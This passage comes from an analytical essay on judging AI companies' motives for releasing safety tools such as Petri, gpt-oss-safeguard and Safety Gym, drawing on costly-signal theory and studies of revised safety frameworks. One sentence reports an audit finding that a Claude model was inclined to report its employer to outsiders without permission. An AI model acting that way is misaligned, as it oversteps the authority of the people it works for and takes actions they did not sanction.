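Sunk costs are weak evidence for most safety tools because the company would have paid much of the money anyway. Anthropic needed Petri for its own audits, so only the additional cost of publishing it counts as a signal. Quek's experiments suggest that small costs persuade few people. Quek asked 1,707 American adults whether an invented country would carry out a threat to go to war, and told them the threat's cost to that country on a scale from 0 to 10. For sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more convincing than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Low costs made the threat more convincing only when they were reducible. These results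 are only a rough guide, because judging an imaginary war is very different from judging a software release.

Maintenance is an instalment cost, which a company pays over time and can stop paying. Quek notes that a promise to keep paying may need a penalty behind it to be credible. A pledge of long-term support is therefore weak evidence at launch and gets stronger only as updates appear. CSET gave a more expensive example, Anthropic's early decision to delay Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Such a delay can lose customers to a rival, whereas a few engineers can keep a test program working.

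A reducible cost would be unusual for a software company, but the company could, for example, deposit $1 million with a foundation and get $200,000 back for each year in which it answered fault reports promptly. If it stopped after one year, the foundation would use the remaining $800,000 to pay someone else to do the work. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose a similar deposit for governments and admit that it is well outside normal policy.

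Patell and Guest also explain why costly signals can fail, using the example of the United States trying to convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive government would gain even more from being believed than a peaceful one, so it would accept any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful one would. The stakes are much lower for a safety tool, but the same problem can arise. A company that plans to rush out a dangerous model may gain more from a reputation for caution than a company that is actually cautious.

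A company's intentions can also change after it releases a tool, because leaders leave or change their minds. Even a sincere release in 2025 is limited evidence of the company's intentions in 2030.

### Licences and promises

An open licence limits a company's control over what it has released. OpenAI can't recall the copies of gpt-oss-safeguard that people have already downloaded. This limit is stronger than a promise because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

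But OpenAI would rarely gain anything by withdrawing a free classifier, so it gave up little by granting the licence. Sceptics are more worried about neglect, which the licence does not prevent. The project page reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* labels the code an archive with "no updates expected". OpenAI had tested the code on Mac OS Mojave, which Apple released in 2018.

The licence does allow outsiders to take over, as they did with Gym, a more general OpenAI toolkit for the same kind of research. The group that took over Gym, from which the Farama Foundation grew, often couldn't install the software correctly at first. That group, not OpenAI, repaired Gym, and it now maintains its own version, Gymnasium.

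Companies can take back a safety promise much more easily than a licence. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared old and new versions of safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Across twelve revisions by seven companies, Zhu found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. In 75% of them, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, such as to a separate document.

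Companies published their own accounts of what was new for eight of the revisions. xAI published none for the other four. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The reader would not learn this for 64% of the significant changes, including new commitments. Even when Zhu counted vague mentions of the subject, the accounts omitted 30% of these changes. By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

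Some of the largest retreats were public. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI did not include in its list of twelve changes a footnote saying that models made from a model below its "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

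Zhu's exact percentages are uncertain. No other person independently classified the changes. Claude models checked the classifications, and their maker is one of the companies in the study. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, although the overall pattern held. Zhu does not claim that the companies hid anything deliberately. The employees who write these summaries may be more interested in what they have added.

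Still, the study shows a weakness in public promises as evidence. A promise constrains a company only if people notice when it is broken. In this respect, a promise to maintain a tool is better than most clauses in a safety framework, because anyone can look up the date of the last update.

### What each kind of evidence shows

A company that wanted only launch coverage has little reason to pay for fixes three years later, so years of maintenance are evidence that it wanted something more. Maintenance also benefits users by keeping the tool working. But it doesn't distinguish concern about safety from ordinary commercial interest. Nvidia and Microsoft, for instance, have commercial reasons to update garak and PyRIT.

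Results that embarrass the developer are better evidence of motive, provided that publishing them harms the company. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, then a recent model, was the most inclined of seven models to report its employer to outsiders without permission. This was more damaging to admit than the poor scores of the much older Claude Opus 3. Companies can also choose to admit only faults that customers will forgive. The most convincing evidence would be a company publishing a serious fault in its newest model before anyone else had found it. This would also be evidence of effect, since it would show that the test can catch faults in a current product.

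Transferring a tool to an independent owner is evidence of the developer's motive if the new owner is free to displease the developer. This is hard to judge for Petri while Meridian Labs' funding is unknown. Anthropic compared Petri's transfer with its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. That donation could have served a commercial purpose, because a shared standard makes it easier for businesses to connect Claude to their own systems. A developer can therefore give up control out of self-interest, but doing so can still make a tool more useful by persuading rivals to trust it.

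A company's own use of a tool is mainly evidence that the tool works. Anthropic's staff need accurate audits before they launch a model, so they would be unlikely to use Petri if it didn't work. Their use of it is almost no evidence of why Anthropic published it, because they could have used it just as well without publishing it.

Use by rivals, such as xAI's audit based on Petri, is also mainly evidence of a tool's effect rather than its developer's motive. Anthropic would have welcomed that use whether its aim was safer models or good publicity.

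What a company withholds limits how much good its release can do, but it is often poor evidence of motive. OpenAI may have kept its stronger internal tool, Safety Reasoner, private to preserve a commercial advantage or to stop attackers from studying the filter that protects ChatGPT. Outsiders would have to see the company's internal discussions to know which reason mattered.

The timing of a release, which people often cite, is weak evidence of motive and no evidence of the tool's effect. If a company gets one damaging news story a month, a tool it releases on a random day has nearly an even chance of appearing within a week before or after one. A consistent pattern would be more persuasive. If 15 of a company's 20 safety releases came in the week before a hearing or a vote, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

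A prominent launch also doesn't show that a company wanted only publicity. OpenAI and ROOST unveiled gpt-oss-safeguard on a panel at the Paris Peace Forum, alongside the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They clearly wanted attention, but a team that cared only about preventing harm would want it too, because people have to hear about a classifier before they can install it.

The share of its budget that a company spends on safety work would show how much the work matters to its managers, but companies rarely publish it. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. That is a substantial share, but it goes to checks on OpenAI's own products rather than to the free model. A company can also raise the figure by relabelling work it already does, such as removing spam. A large budget wouldn't prove that a tool was effective either, and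 a small team can write a useful one.

### A worked example

An observer can combine evidence about motive using likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. The observer starts with their odds from before seeing the evidence, then multiplies them by the ratio for each item.

Suppose an observer thinks a release is equally likely to be mainly for safety or mainly for publicity, so the odds are 1 to 1. The probabilities in the table are invented.

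| Evidence | Probability if mainly safety | Probability if mainly publicity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company maintains the tool for years | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| An independent organisation controls it | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| The company publishes results critical of itself | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 |
| The announcement links to job openings | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the observer finds all four, the odds in favour of safety become 1 × 2.33 × 2.00 × 3.33 × 0.95 ≈ 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

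The link to job openings is almost no help in separating a contribution from publicity. It shows that the company wants recruits, but nearly every company would include such a link whatever its main motive.

Missing evidence also changes the observer's odds. If the company abandoned the tool, for example, the ratio for maintenance would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43, which would cut the odds by more than half.

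However, the observer can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent, meaning that among releases with the same motive, knowing about one item doesn't help to predict the others. Maintenance, independent control and self-criticism probably don't meet this condition, because a large, well-organised company may do all three as a matter of routine, while a disorganised startup may do none, however sincere its founders are.

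If the three items are independent, then on average 14 of every 100 releases made mainly for safety would have all three (100 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50), compared with 0.9 of every 100 made mainly for publicity (100 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.15).

Suppose that 10 of the 100 publicity releases come from sophisticated companies that deliberately do all three. The other 90 do them less often, so the group totals are still 30, 20 and 15, as in the table. If the items are independent among those 90, about 10.1 of the 100 publicity releases will have all three. The combined ratio drops from 15.6 to about 1.4 (14 ÷ 10.1). After the observer includes the link to job openings, the odds are about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of 57%.

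The three items could also overlap among the safety releases. If they overlap as much as possible in both groups, 40 safety releases and 15 publicity releases will have all three, and the final odds will be about 2.5 to 1. The conclusion depends heavily on how often the items occur together, which nobody has measured for real releases.

Sophisticated companies have good reason to imitate this evidence, because informed people look for it. A company could pay two engineers to maintain the tool, help fund a nonprofit to run it and publish a frank account of a few minor faults. The expense might be small compared with the benefit of attracting one or two scarce researchers or reassuring an important regulator. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate, and how its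 meaning might change once people reward it. By that reasoning, evidence becomes slightly less convincing when critics publish it in a list, because companies then know what to imitate.

Imitation can still help users, because a well-maintained filter protects them whatever the company's motive. Independent control and harsh self-criticism are harder to fake without risk to the company. A nonprofit with secure funding can publish whatever it likes, and admitting a serious fault can drive customers away.

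### Three tools compared

This evidence has many gaps for real releases. The table lists it for Petri, gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Gym, with "unknown" where the information does not appear to be public.

| Evidence | Petri | gpt-oss-safeguard | Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Two major updates within eight months of the October 2025 launch | New policies after five months; plans for the model itself unknown | Active development ended within two years |
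| Use inside the company | Yes, on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI uses the related Safety Reasoner; use of the public model unknown | Yes, in OpenAI's research |
| Results that embarrass the maker | Yes, including faults in Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes, OpenAI reported several weaknesses | Unlikely, since it tested training methods rather than products |
| Independent control | Meridian Labs since May 2026; its funding for this work unknown | No; ROOST runs a user community, partly with OpenAI's money | No, though outsiders built a successor |
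| Use by rivals | Yes, xAI adapted it | Unknown, apart from comparison tests | University researchers used it; use by rival companies unknown |
| What the company held back | Unknown | Safety Reasoner and the training examples | Unknown |
| Timing | No known link to a scandal or law | Two months after the Raine family sued OpenAI; any connection unknown | Unknown |
| Share of the budget | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

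Petri has the best record of the three, but it is too new to be much evidence about maintenance. Anthropic had run it for only about seven months when Meridian Labs took over. If Petri is still well maintained in 2030, Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute may deserve more of the credit than Anthropic, unless Anthropic has paid for the work.

The evidence on gpt-oss-safeguard is mixed. OpenAI disclosed that the smaller model is weak at following instructions, an awkward admission about a safety product. But OpenAI still controls any new versions. It continued the work after the launch by publishing teen-safety policies in March 2026, although writing policies takes far fewer resources than training a better classifier.

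Safety Gym has the worst maintenance record, but it is hard to see as a publicity stunt. A company that wanted headlines could have chosen something more exciting than simulated robots avoiding hazards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's researchers admitted in their launch post that the hardest tasks were probably too difficult for the methods of the time. Most likely, the team made something useful for its own research, shared it and moved on to other work.

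Safety Gym is therefore a reason not to read bad intentions into every abandoned tool. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A manager who moves two engineers to another project, for example, may not realise that outsiders will see the move as a statement about safety.

### Studies that would settle more

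Researchers could compare safety tools that companies announced with those the same companies published quietly. They might collect 200 tools from developers' public code repositories and record which had a press release or blog post. Two years after each release, they would check whether the tool still installed, whether anyone had answered its bug reports and whether the company had updated it. A desire for publicity would be a poor explanation for the maintenance if companies maintained the quiet tools just as well, but a better one if they maintained only the tools they had announced.

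Comparing the maintenance of announced and unannounced tools could still mislead, because companies probably announce their best tools. Matching tools by type, size and age would help. A cooperative company could run a better test by randomly choosing which of its minor releases to announce. Any later difference in maintenance would then probably come from the announcement rather than the tool's quality. The experiment would also show how much publicity increases use, which matters to anyone who thinks a safety team should avoid publicity.

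To measure a tool's effect, researchers would need to trace the faults that people fixed because of it. Users could report each fault to a confidential register, along with the tool and version that found it and whether they fixed it. The researchers would then run other free tools on a copy of the unrepaired system. Suppose users of a new test report 50 faults and fix 35, and the other tools would have caught 25 of the 35. The new test accounts for about ten repairs, minus any that users would have made without a test.

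Such a register would have its own bias, because companies would be more willing to report minor faults than serious ones. Researchers could reduce this bias by recruiting 100 businesses before any of them runs the test and following them all, including those that find nothing or give up during installation. They should also check a sample of the systems that passed, in case the test made their owners overconfident.

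Finally, companies could disclose the resources they put into their tools. The most useful figures would be the staff time and computing used to build each tool, the additional cost of publishing it and the amount set aside for maintenance. Outsiders would also learn a good deal from a list of tools that staff wanted to publish but managers refused to release.

Companies may have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without revealing all the evidence. An auditor could report, for example, that a company spent at least $1 million maintaining its public tests and refused to release three other tests, without describing those three. He also points out that when regulations require certain disclosures, no company puts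 itself at a disadvantage by making them alone. To discourage false claims, he proposes rewarding whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does in financial fraud cases.
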